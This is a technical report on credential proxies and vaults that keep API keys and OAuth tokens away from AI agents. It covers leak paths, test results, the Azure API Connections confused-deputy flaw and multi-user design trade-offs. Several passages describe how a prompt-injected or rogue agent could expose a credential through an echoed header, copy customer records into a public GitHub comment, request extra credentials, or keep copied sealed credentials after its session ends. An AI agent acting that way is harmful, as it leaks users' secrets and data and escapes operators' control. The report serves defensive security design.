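An agent can also deliberately expose a credential if the proxy replaces placeholders too freely. For example, it could write `__github_token__` in a GitHub comment. If the proxy replaced the placeholder there, GitHub would publish the real credential, and both the agent and everyone else could read it.

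Infisical's article on credential brokering describes the proxy as replacing a placeholder wherever it appears in a request. The open-source Agent Vault is more restrictive, according to its documentation. The operator chooses whether the proxy replaces placeholders in the path, the query (the part of a web address after the question mark) or the headers (information about the request). The proxy does not replace placeholders in the body, so a comment sent there would show only the placeholder. If the operator selects headers, however, the proxy searches all of them, and an agent could expose the credential by putting the placeholder in a header that the service repeats.

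Restricting where the proxy inserts a credential does not help when a service receives it in the proper place and repeats it in the response. The proxy then has to search the response and remove the secret. AgentSecrets does this automatically, and agentsh's *Policy Reference* describes a setting for it.

A filter that searches responses only for the exact secret can miss it in another form. With HTTP Basic, a common login method, the proxy encodes the username and password together and sends them in a header. If the service repeats that header in its response, anyone who sees it can decode the password, so the filter has to look for both the original and encoded forms.

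A filter also cannot recognize a secret it has never stored. If the GitHub credential allowed the agent to create more credentials, GitHub could return a new one that the filter would miss. It is safer to block requests that create credentials, either by restricting the permitted paths or by using a GitHub credential without that permission.

### Evidence that the secrets stay hidden

The most direct test of a working product was run on 27 September 2026 by Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, the company that makes it. They tested Corvic Security Vault, which adds credentials to requests from code in Corvic's sandbox. One experiment used a connection to GitHub and the other a connection to FRED, an economic data service. They set out the expected result of each security check beforehand, and all 16 checks had the expected result.

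An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that sent it had no credential. The researchers found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables. They also looked for 12 files where programs commonly keep credentials, and none existed. Requests to OpenAI failed because they contained no credential, even when the GitHub connection was active, which suggests that the vault did not send GitHub's credential to an unrelated service.

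Kenney and colleagues also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and none of the responses contained a credential. This is good evidence that the vault restricts destinations, but not that it filters responses, because the vault had not sent these services a credential. Testing the filter would require an approved service that repeats the credential. The researchers did not test an approved service that had been compromised or one that redirects requests elsewhere.

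The FRED connection did not expose its key, but it also did not work, because the vault put the key in a header and FRED expects it in the web address.

CapSeal is a research prototype that runs beside the agent on the same machine. The paper's abstract mentions only an evaluation plan, but Jin and colleagues also report results. They compared CapSeal with two setups that gave the agent direct access to its secrets. The scripted tests covered legitimate work, attempts to make the agent disclose a secret, and attempts to use a secret for a forbidden site or command. Some tests used an API key for web requests (HTTP), and others used an SSH credential to run commands on a server.

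| Result | Each setup with direct access | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the API key | 100% of trials | 0% |
| Disclosed the SSH credential | 0% | 0% |
| Used a credential for something forbidden | 0% | 0% |
| Completed the legitimate task | 100% | 100% |

The reported confidence intervals imply about 100 trials behind each figure for forbidden use and for completed tasks.

The large difference in API key disclosure follows almost directly from the design, since an agent cannot disclose a key it never receives. The other rows show no difference between the systems. No attempt at forbidden use succeeded under either arrangement, so that test does not show that CapSeal's restrictions work better than direct access.

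CapSeal added little delay in tests where all the servers were local. A typical web request took 0.309 milliseconds, compared with 0.160 without it, so 500 requests in a row would take about 75 milliseconds longer. An SSH command took 7.678 milliseconds instead of 7.470. A proxy on a separate machine would add network delays.

The healthcare deployment provides evidence of the problem, but not that Maiti's proposed solution works. That solution is a credential sidecar, a helper program that runs in its own container beside each agent. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the sidecar adds the API key and forwards the request to the service. gVisor, a layer between the agent and the machine's kernel, reduces the risk of running the agent and sidecar side by side.

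Maiti's abstract describes this architecture as deployed, but the paper later calls it the "current migration target". The company fixed the four most serious audit findings without the sidecar, by removing keys from startup files and restricting who could read the credential files.

The audit also depended on an AI agent that could log in to all nine machines to search for exposed secrets, so it could read the secrets it found. Maiti calls the agent the most valuable target in the fleet.

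None of this work measures how often a proxy fails because of mistakes in its own code. Bhinder, whose company TRM Labs extended Agent Vault to read secrets from HashiCorp Vault, warns that a bug could leak a key or insert the wrong one. An AI agent wrote the extension, and other AI agents reviewed it. The reviewers found that the extension did not validate one of its own credentials at startup, so a faulty credential would have caused an unexplained failure later. Bhinder fixed or documented every problem they raised.

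### Harmful use of an authorized action

Even a proxy that works perfectly will insert credentials into harmful requests if its rules allow them. Suppose an agent may read a company's customer records and comment on a public GitHub project. A prompt injection could make the agent copy the records into a comment, where the attacker could read them without obtaining a credential. The agent has permission for both actions, and both requests would look ordinary in the log.

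The Drift intruder had to steal OAuth tokens before exporting companies' records, but someone who can influence an agent through what it reads does not need to steal a credential.

Kenney and colleagues used scores of up to 25 to estimate how much a vault reduces eight threats. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. For prompt injection through material the agent reads, it fell from 25 to 12, and for a connection with too many permissions, only from 20 to 15. The researchers based these scores on judgment and did not test the vault with a real agent under attack. But the small reduction for excessive permissions makes sense, because moving a credential into a vault does not change what the credential permits.

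The operator can reduce that risk by giving the agent weaker credentials. An agent that only reads bug reports should use a GitHub credential that cannot delete or publish anything. When a service does not offer narrow permissions, the proxy can provide similar protection by restricting the methods and paths it allows.

CapSeal can also check the form of a request's contents. For example, a rule could accept only model requests with a fixed set of fields. For SSH, CapSeal runs the command itself, accepts only approved kinds of commands and verifies the server's identity. These checks are less useful for free text. A rule can require a GitHub comment to be text of a certain length, but it cannot easily determine whether that text contains a private record.

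Human approval can stop some of the remaining harmful actions. Kenney and colleagues recommend it for deletions, bulk exports, publishing and money transfers. Infisical offers a separate service for agents that need to connect to a company's own databases and servers. With it, the company can require approval for access and replay recorded sessions. Approving access to a database is less protective than approving each query, because the agent may receive a harmful instruction after the connection opens.

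Restricting the sites an agent can contact also helps. If the proxy forwards requests to unlisted sites, an agent can read records through an approved connection and send them anywhere. Blocking unlisted sites prevents this, but the GitHub comment would still get through.

### Azure API Connections

A flaw in Azure allowed an attacker to make a shared service use other customers' stored credentials. Azure's API Connections let an automated workflow call other systems, for example to fetch a password from Key Vault. According to Vectra AI's *Azure's Hidden Operators*, the connection stores what the workflow needs to authenticate, and Azure often creates the connection automatically when a customer adds a step that calls another system.

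Gulbrandsrud (2025), of the security firm Binary Security, reported in *Azure's Weakest Link* that anyone could use API Connections to take over any other connection worldwide and get full access to the system behind it. The firm had published an earlier report on API Connections in March 2025. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned that the flaw could expose data in Key Vault, Azure's SQL databases and outside services such as Jira, Salesforce and Slack.

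The flaw arose because customers' connections relied on a shared Microsoft service that was authorized to use all of them. An attacker could start with a connection they controlled, so Azure would accept the request, then write part of the request's address to lead the shared service to another customer's connection. The service would then call that customer's system with the customer's stored credentials.

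Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack, because someone without the necessary rights tricks a more powerful program into acting for them. The attacker could use the stored credentials without reading them. But if the connection led to Key Vault, the response could contain other secrets, so the right to use one credential could let the attacker read many more.

Microsoft responded by blocking address patterns that could lead from one connection to another, and Gulbrandsrud received $40,000 for the discovery. Blocking known patterns is weaker than checking ownership, because an attacker may find a pattern the filter misses. A more reliable check would work out the final address first and then confirm that the caller may use the connection it leads to.

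An agent secret proxy needs the same check just before it inserts a credential. Infisical looks up which services each agent may use, but the proxy fetches the secrets with its own identity, which can read the credentials of all the agents it serves. The separation between agents therefore depends on the proxy selecting the right credential every time. If a software bug let one agent's request select another agent's service, the proxy could use the wrong person's credential, even though neither agent could read it.

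## Limiting losses when one proxy serves many users

A proxy that serves many users can read all of their credentials, so one intrusion may affect everyone. Suppose a proxy has 10,000 users, each with credentials for five services, such as email, a calendar, GitHub, Slack and a customer database. An attacker could get up to 50,000 credentials, depending on how the operator stores them.

The table compares five designs under three assumptions: the operator keeps encryption keys apart from the data, each agent session acts for one user, and an administrator can change permissions and destinations wherever the design allows. "Use" means using a value without revealing it.

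| Design | Database copied | One agent session taken over | Administrator account stolen | Running proxy compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store, one key | Nothing readable; all 50,000 if the key leaks too | Use of 5 | All 50,000 | All 50,000 |
| One store, a key per user | Nothing readable; 5 for each key that leaks | Use of 5 | All 50,000 | All 50,000, unless a key works only while its user is signed in |
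| A proxy per user | Nothing readable; 5 if that proxy's key leaks too | Use of 5 | 5, or all 50,000 if one account manages every proxy | 5, or all 50,000 if every proxy has the same flaw |
| Sealed credentials kept by the client | Nothing readable; all 50,000 if the proxy's private key leaks too | Use of 5, possibly after the session ends | Use of all 50,000 at approved sites | Credentials used during the intrusion, plus any sealed copies the attacker obtains |
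| Short-lived credentials for each task | Nothing readable; all long-lived credentials if the key leaks too | Copies of the current task's credentials, plus any others the broker approves | Short-lived credentials for any user | Up to all 50,000 long-lived credentials |

### One store for everyone

A thief who copies a database of 50,000 values encrypted under one key can't read any of them without that key. AgentCore Identity, an AWS service that stores credentials for AI agents, works this way. According to AWS's *Data encryption*, it encrypts the OAuth tokens in a vault with a single configured key, which belongs to either AWS or the customer.

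An attacker who takes over a user's agent session, perhaps through prompt injection, can use that user's five credentials until the session ends. No design fully prevents this, because the agent needs the credentials for its work. The proxy can only limit the loss by refusing requests for other users' credentials.

A stolen administrator account is much more dangerous, because the thief can collect all 50,000 credentials by redirecting them to their own server. An intruder inside the running proxy can also collect them all, because the proxy must be able to decrypt any credential an agent might need.

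Giving each user a separate key limits the damage from one leaked key to five credentials. It does not stop the administrator from redirecting credentials, because the proxy would still decrypt each one before sending it to the new destination. It also does not stop an intruder in the proxy if the proxy can fetch any key at any time. If each key works only while its user is signed in, the intruder gets only the credentials of people who sign in during the intrusion. But many agents work overnight without their users, so the proxy needs another way to obtain those keys.

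A separate key service could cap how many users' credentials the proxy can get decrypted in a day, as long as the service did the decryption itself and never released the keys. The cap must be high enough for normal traffic. If 4,000 users are active on a busy day, a cap of 4,000 would let an intruder reach all 10,000 users' credentials within three days.

### A proxy for each user

If 10,000 separate proxies each hold five credentials, breaking into one exposes only those five. Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals* describes a proxy that runs on the same machine as the agent's container. The proxy receives only the environment variables it needs, so an attacker who compromised it would not automatically get the machine's other secrets.

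Operators still have to install and update the proxies, and few would use 10,000 separate logins to do it. If one account can install software on every proxy, a thief with that account can collect all 50,000 credentials. A malicious update could have the same effect, as happened on many separately run machines in the LiteLLM attack.

### Sealed credentials

Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, built a proxy called tokenizer that does not store any credentials. In *Tokenized Tokens*, the company explains that it wanted to keep secrets out of its main web application, the part of its system whose security it trusted least. The proxy has a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to seal a credential that only the proxy can open:

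1. When the application receives an API key for an outside service, it encrypts the key with the proxy's public key.
2. The application stores the sealed credential, which it cannot open.
3. To call the outside service, the application sends its request to the proxy and includes the sealed credential.
4. The proxy opens the credential, inserts it into the request and forwards the request to the service.

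The application briefly handles the original API key in the first step. For OAuth, Fly.io avoids this with a second program, ssokenizer, which completes the login and gives the application only a sealed OAuth token.

Fly.io lets whoever seals a credential include a list of approved sites, so that an attacker who controls the application cannot redirect the credential elsewhere. The list is inside the sealed credential, so an administrator of the application cannot change it later. A thief with that administrator's account could use all 50,000 credentials at the approved sites but could not read them.

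But access is harder to cancel, because the proxy keeps no records and so has no list of sessions to end. An agent could copy its sealed credentials, along with any password the proxy requires, and keep using them from any machine that can reach the proxy. To stop this, the operator would have to cancel the credentials at GitHub and the other services, or replace the proxy's keys and reseal everyone's credentials.

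An intruder in the running proxy sees only the credentials that pass through it, but can also take the private key. Anyone with that key and the application's database could decrypt all 50,000 credentials offline, without sending a request that the proxy could log. An attacker therefore normally has to steal from two systems to get every credential. This protection is weaker if the same administrators or servers run both systems.

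Fly.io designed the tokenizer for its own application. In *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a developer on the company's forum proposes using it between sandboxed AI agents and services such as GitHub.

### Short-lived credentials for each task

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a broker that gives an agent a temporary credential for one task. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards. The draft expired on 30 September 2026 and was never a standard.

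In one of its examples, an agent requests 60 seconds of access to post a message in a Slack channel. A policy service, which cannot read any credentials, decides whether to allow the request. If it does, it sends a signed approval to a delivery service. The delivery service uses a long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived one and gives that to the agent, which then contacts Slack directly.

The agent must also state why it needs access. The broker logs the reason but does not use it to decide whether to grant access, because an attacker could make the agent write a persuasive one.

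Unlike a proxy that inserts credentials into requests, this design reveals a working credential to the agent. A thief could copy the Slack credential, but it would expire within a minute. A hijacked agent could also request more credentials, and the policy service approves low-risk requests automatically.

For services that do not issue short-lived credentials, CB4A normally uses a proxy that inserts the long-lived one. CB4A also allows the broker to give the agent the long-lived credential and revoke it afterwards, but Hartman advises against this because the credential stays valid if the revocation fails.

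Hartman separates the policy and delivery services so that an attacker who breaks into one does not gain the other's powers. An attacker who controls the policy service cannot read the long-lived credentials, but could approve short-lived credentials for every user because the delivery service accepts any approval with a valid signature.

An intruder in the delivery service is a greater threat, which Hartman rates as critical. The service erases each long-lived credential after using it, which limits what an intruder finds in memory. But the intruder might be able to fetch the remaining credentials from the vault. The vault could prevent this by requiring a signed approval before releasing each credential, a check that CB4A does not specify.

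The broker may need far fewer than 50,000 long-lived credentials. For instance, a GitHub app's key can produce short-lived credentials for every account that installed the app. This leaves fewer secrets to guard, but a thief who stole that key could reach all 10,000 users' GitHub accounts.

### How AgentCore ties an OAuth token to a user

AWS's AgentCore Identity and Auth0's Token Vault store OAuth tokens that let agents act for users. Both have a reveal interface, since they can return a token to the program that requests it. Their protection depends on which programs can request which users' tokens.

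In AgentCore, the safer route starts with a JWT, a signed statement from a login provider about who the user is. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* recommends this route for production systems that have a login provider:

1. The user signs in, and the application sends the JWT to AgentCore with its request to the agent.
2. AgentCore checks who issued the JWT, whether the signature is valid and whether it has expired. It then gives the agent a signed pass that identifies both the agent and the user.
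3. The agent presents the pass and asks for the user's OAuth token for a service such as Google Drive.
4. The vault returns the OAuth token. If the user has not yet given permission, it returns a link where they can do so.

According to AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*, only the agent-user pair that originally obtained a credential can retrieve it. An agent working for Alice should therefore be unable to get Bob's OAuth token.

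API keys may be less closely tied to a user. AWS's *GetResourceApiKey* explains that an agent presents its pass and names a credential provider, and the vault returns that provider's key. If a company stores one shared key for a provider, every user's session may receive it. Administrators can restrict which agents can access a provider's credentials, according to AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity*.

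A vault can also link an OAuth token to the wrong user when it first stores the token. If Alice accidentally sends her permission link to Bob and he approves it, the vault could store access to Bob's account under Alice's name. AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding* addresses this risk by tying the approval to the session of the user who requested it.

Since April 2026, AgentCore has also been able to exchange a user's OAuth token for a narrower one that works with a single service. The new OAuth token identifies both the user and the agent, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). The service can then tell the agent's actions from the user's.

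### Programs that can name any user

AgentCore also lets trusted programs state which user they are acting for without proving it. AWS's *get_workload_access_token_for_user_id* function needs only an agent's name and a user ID to return a workload access token. A program that can call this function and retrieve OAuth tokens could go through a list of user IDs and collect the OAuth token of every user whose token the company stores this way. A related permission, `InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser`, lets a program run an agent for any user it names.

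AWS advises companies to give that permission only to trusted callers and limit it to particular agents. The calling program should take the user ID from a verified login, because a user who could type in an ID could impersonate someone else. AWS also recommends logging which caller supplied each ID. AWS says its permission system can filter requests by user ID, which might suit a job that serves a small, fixed group.

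Other cloud companies offer the same choice. Alibaba Cloud's *Obtain a workload access token* describes one function that verifies a JWT and another that accepts a user ID, and calls the JWT method the most secure.

AWS's own service for running agents is also a privileged caller. The *BedrockAgentCoreRuntimeIdentityServiceRolePolicy* lets it obtain passes for every agent in a customer's default directory, including by user ID. It needs this broad access to start agents for different users, but a flaw in the service could let one user reach another's credentials, as happened with Azure's API Connections.

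Auth0's ordinary exchange is stricter. According to Auth0's *Token Vault*, the application must present the user's valid Auth0 token (a login credential) and receives an OAuth token for that same user's account at the outside service. A thief who stole only the application's credentials could not use this exchange. The vault also keeps separate records for each organization a user belongs to, according to Auth0's *Token Vault with Organizations Support Is Generally Available*.

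Background agents cannot present a user's login credential when the user is away. Auth0 therefore offers an exception called the privileged worker, which uses its own private key to sign a statement naming the user it acts for. According to the July 2026 beta documentation, the statement must include a one-time number and a reason for the access, and Auth0 rejects it after 60 seconds.

Auth0 has since narrowed what the worker can request. The July version also let it request refresh tokens, which would have given a thief longer-lasting access, but the current documentation mentions only access tokens. Under the current rules in Auth0's *Privileged Worker Token Exchange with Token Vault*, a worker can call only from listed internet addresses and can reach at most five connected services, with at most 20 permissions in total.

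Auth0's *Token Vault Privileged Worker* says a thief with a worker's credential would get only a small part of the vault, not every user's data. But the limits it describes restrict which services and permissions a worker can use, and Auth0 describes no limit on the number of users. If 10,000 users all connect the same five services, one worker could obtain all 50,000 OAuth tokens without exceeding those limits. The list of allowed IP addresses would stop a thief who had only the private key, but not one who controlled the worker's server.

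The privileged worker may still be safer than the alternative Auth0 describes, in which developers store users' refresh tokens in their own database. A company could also limit the number of users by putting a small service in front of the worker. Each job would have a fixed list of users, and the service would refuse requests for anyone else.

### Which payment controls carry over

Omitting the reveal function works at least as well for agents' credentials as for cards. Staff rarely need to read an API key that an agent uses. A company can even switch proxies without exporting the credentials, by asking users to reconnect their accounts. But a company with 50,000 connections to renew may be tempted to build an export function instead.

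Separating administrator rights also carries over, as long as the right to change a credential's destination is treated as a right to read it. Fly.io's main application can save customers' secrets in HashiCorp Vault but cannot read them back, so an intruder might overwrite the secrets but could not easily steal them. For emergencies, Hartman would require two people to authorize any bypass of the policy service, and the bypass would end after 30 minutes by default. These controls are harder to apply in a small company with only one administrator.

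A distinct-record budget can limit how many different users' credentials a caller uses. This works better for agent sessions than for fraud analysts, because each session works for one user and its budget can be set to one user. An attacker would have to take over 10,000 sessions to reach all 10,000 users.

The budget gives little protection when one nightly job serves all 10,000 users, because normal use already reaches everyone. If the work were split into 20 jobs, each with a fixed list of 500 users, a thief who took over one job could reach at most 2,500 credentials, even if nobody noticed the theft for months.

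Alerts based on volume work less well because agents' workloads vary so much. An agent might make 20, 15, 900, 40 and 25 requests on five successive days if it had to update hundreds of files on the third. It would average 200 requests a day, with a standard deviation of about 350. An alert set three standard deviations above the average would not trigger until the agent had made about 1,250 requests in a day, about 50 times its daily median.

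Hartman acknowledges that an agent may need to write to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next. Yet CB4A compares requests with past behaviour to decide which ones need human approval. An agent with varied work could generate so many approval requests that people stop reading them carefully. Hartman suggests limiting the number of requests and occasionally testing reviewers with harmless requests that look suspicious.

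Alerts for events that should never happen are more reliable. An operator can add decoy credentials to the store, as with decoy cards. The operator can also compare the proxy's log with the logs of outside services. If GitHub records a request that the proxy never sent, someone has probably copied the credential. This comparison requires access to GitHub's logs, which the operator may not have for users' personal accounts.

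Limits on volume also do not prevent the most serious single actions. A thief usually needs many PANs to cause a large loss, but one authorized request could delete a software project or, as in the Drift theft, export thousands of support cases. A limit of one user and one request would allow either. Narrow permissions and human approval for destructive actions therefore matter more for agents than for card vaults.

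An operator can stop all use through a proxy by shutting it down, which is enough if the attacker never obtained copies of the credentials. Otherwise, each outside service has to cancel the credentials it issued. That can be quick for OAuth tokens, as with Drift. But if one of each user's five credentials is an API key that the user created, up to 10,000 people may have to cancel their own keys.

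Revoking a short-lived credential can be difficult too. fnox, a tool that supplies secrets to programs on a developer's own machine, tries to revoke the credentials it obtained for a command when the command ends. Some services accept a revocation only from a caller that presents the credential, so fnox can keep an encrypted copy. Without the copy, it may only be able to mark the credential as revoked in its own records. Hartman also warns that a service may accept a revoked credential for a while because it has cached an earlier decision to allow access.

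Shutting down the proxy would interrupt every user's agents, so an operator might hesitate while the evidence was unclear. Separate off switches for each user and each service would make it easier to act early.

### One proxy or many

A central proxy lets an operator respond quickly to misuse for all users. If the operator learns that agents are misusing a GitHub function, it can block that function for 10,000 users with one change. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* makes a similar case for managing agents in one directory, checking every request and logging every operation.

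A shared log can also show attacks that separate logs would hide. If an attacker takes over 300 agents and makes two unusual requests through each, each agent's log may look normal, but the 600 requests together could show a clear pattern. The log is complete only if agents cannot avoid the proxy, so Hartman recommends blocking their direct connections to outside services.

The drawback is that an intruder in the running proxy may get all 50,000 credentials, and a failure can stop every agent. CB4A also stops issuing credentials when its log is unavailable. This keeps the record complete, but a logging fault would halt new work for everyone.

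If separate proxies share no weakness, an attacker must break into each one to reach all the credentials. This does not necessarily lower the expected loss, as the comparison of card databases showed. The operator also has to maintain 10,000 systems. If 98% of them install an urgent security fix within a week, 200 proxies with 1,000 credentials are still exposed. Cancelling access and investigating an attack also take longer when the controls and logs are spread across many systems.

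An operator can keep rules and logs central without putting all the credentials in one place. For example, it could run 20 proxies for 500 users each, with separate keys and administrator accounts. All of them could follow rules from one policy service and send their logs to another system that holds no credentials. An intruder in one proxy would reach at most 2,500 credentials.

The policy service should be able to block requests but not add destinations. Otherwise, a thief who controlled it could redirect all 50,000 credentials. The operator would also have to stagger updates, for example by trying each one on a single proxy first, although this delays urgent fixes, as a dependency cooldown does. For an operator of this size, 20 proxies look like a better compromise than one or 10,000.

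### Credentials that cannot leave the hardware

Hardware-bound credentials could reduce the number of secrets that need to be stored. A security chip creates a private key and never releases it. The chip signs each request an agent makes, and the outside service checks the signature with the matching public key. A thief who copied a database of these public keys could not use them to impersonate the agents.

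Parts of this arrangement are already available. In HKU SPACE's *Authenticate with Private Key JWT using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*, AWS's key management service signs a login request with a private key that never leaves the service. A login provider checks the signature and returns an OAuth token, which AgentCore passes to the agent. This protects the long-lived key, but a thief could still copy the OAuth token from the agent unless the token is also tied to a key.

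A method called DPoP provides that tie. The agent signs each request with its own private key, and the service accepts the OAuth token only with a valid signature. A thief who copies both the OAuth token and the key can defeat this, so keeping the key in a chip would strengthen the protection. Auth0 made DPoP generally available on its Enterprise plans in 2026.

The main obstacle is that outside services have to support such signatures. *Tokenized Tokens* notes that most secrets are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has them. In CB4A, when a service does not support DPoP, a proxy checks the agent's signature and then inserts an ordinary credential. This protects the connection between the agent and the proxy, but the proxy must again store secrets that a thief could copy.

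Hardware keys also work poorly for agents that run in temporary containers, because an agent may start on a different machine for each task and its key cannot move with it. The operator would have to register every machine, replace keys when hardware fails, and possibly ask 10,000 users to approve new keys at five services. Hartman includes hardware checks only in the most advanced of CB4A's three levels and requires them only for large companies.

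A chip that holds an agent's key also cannot distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. An attacker who hijacks the agent can therefore use the agent to get requests signed without copying the key.
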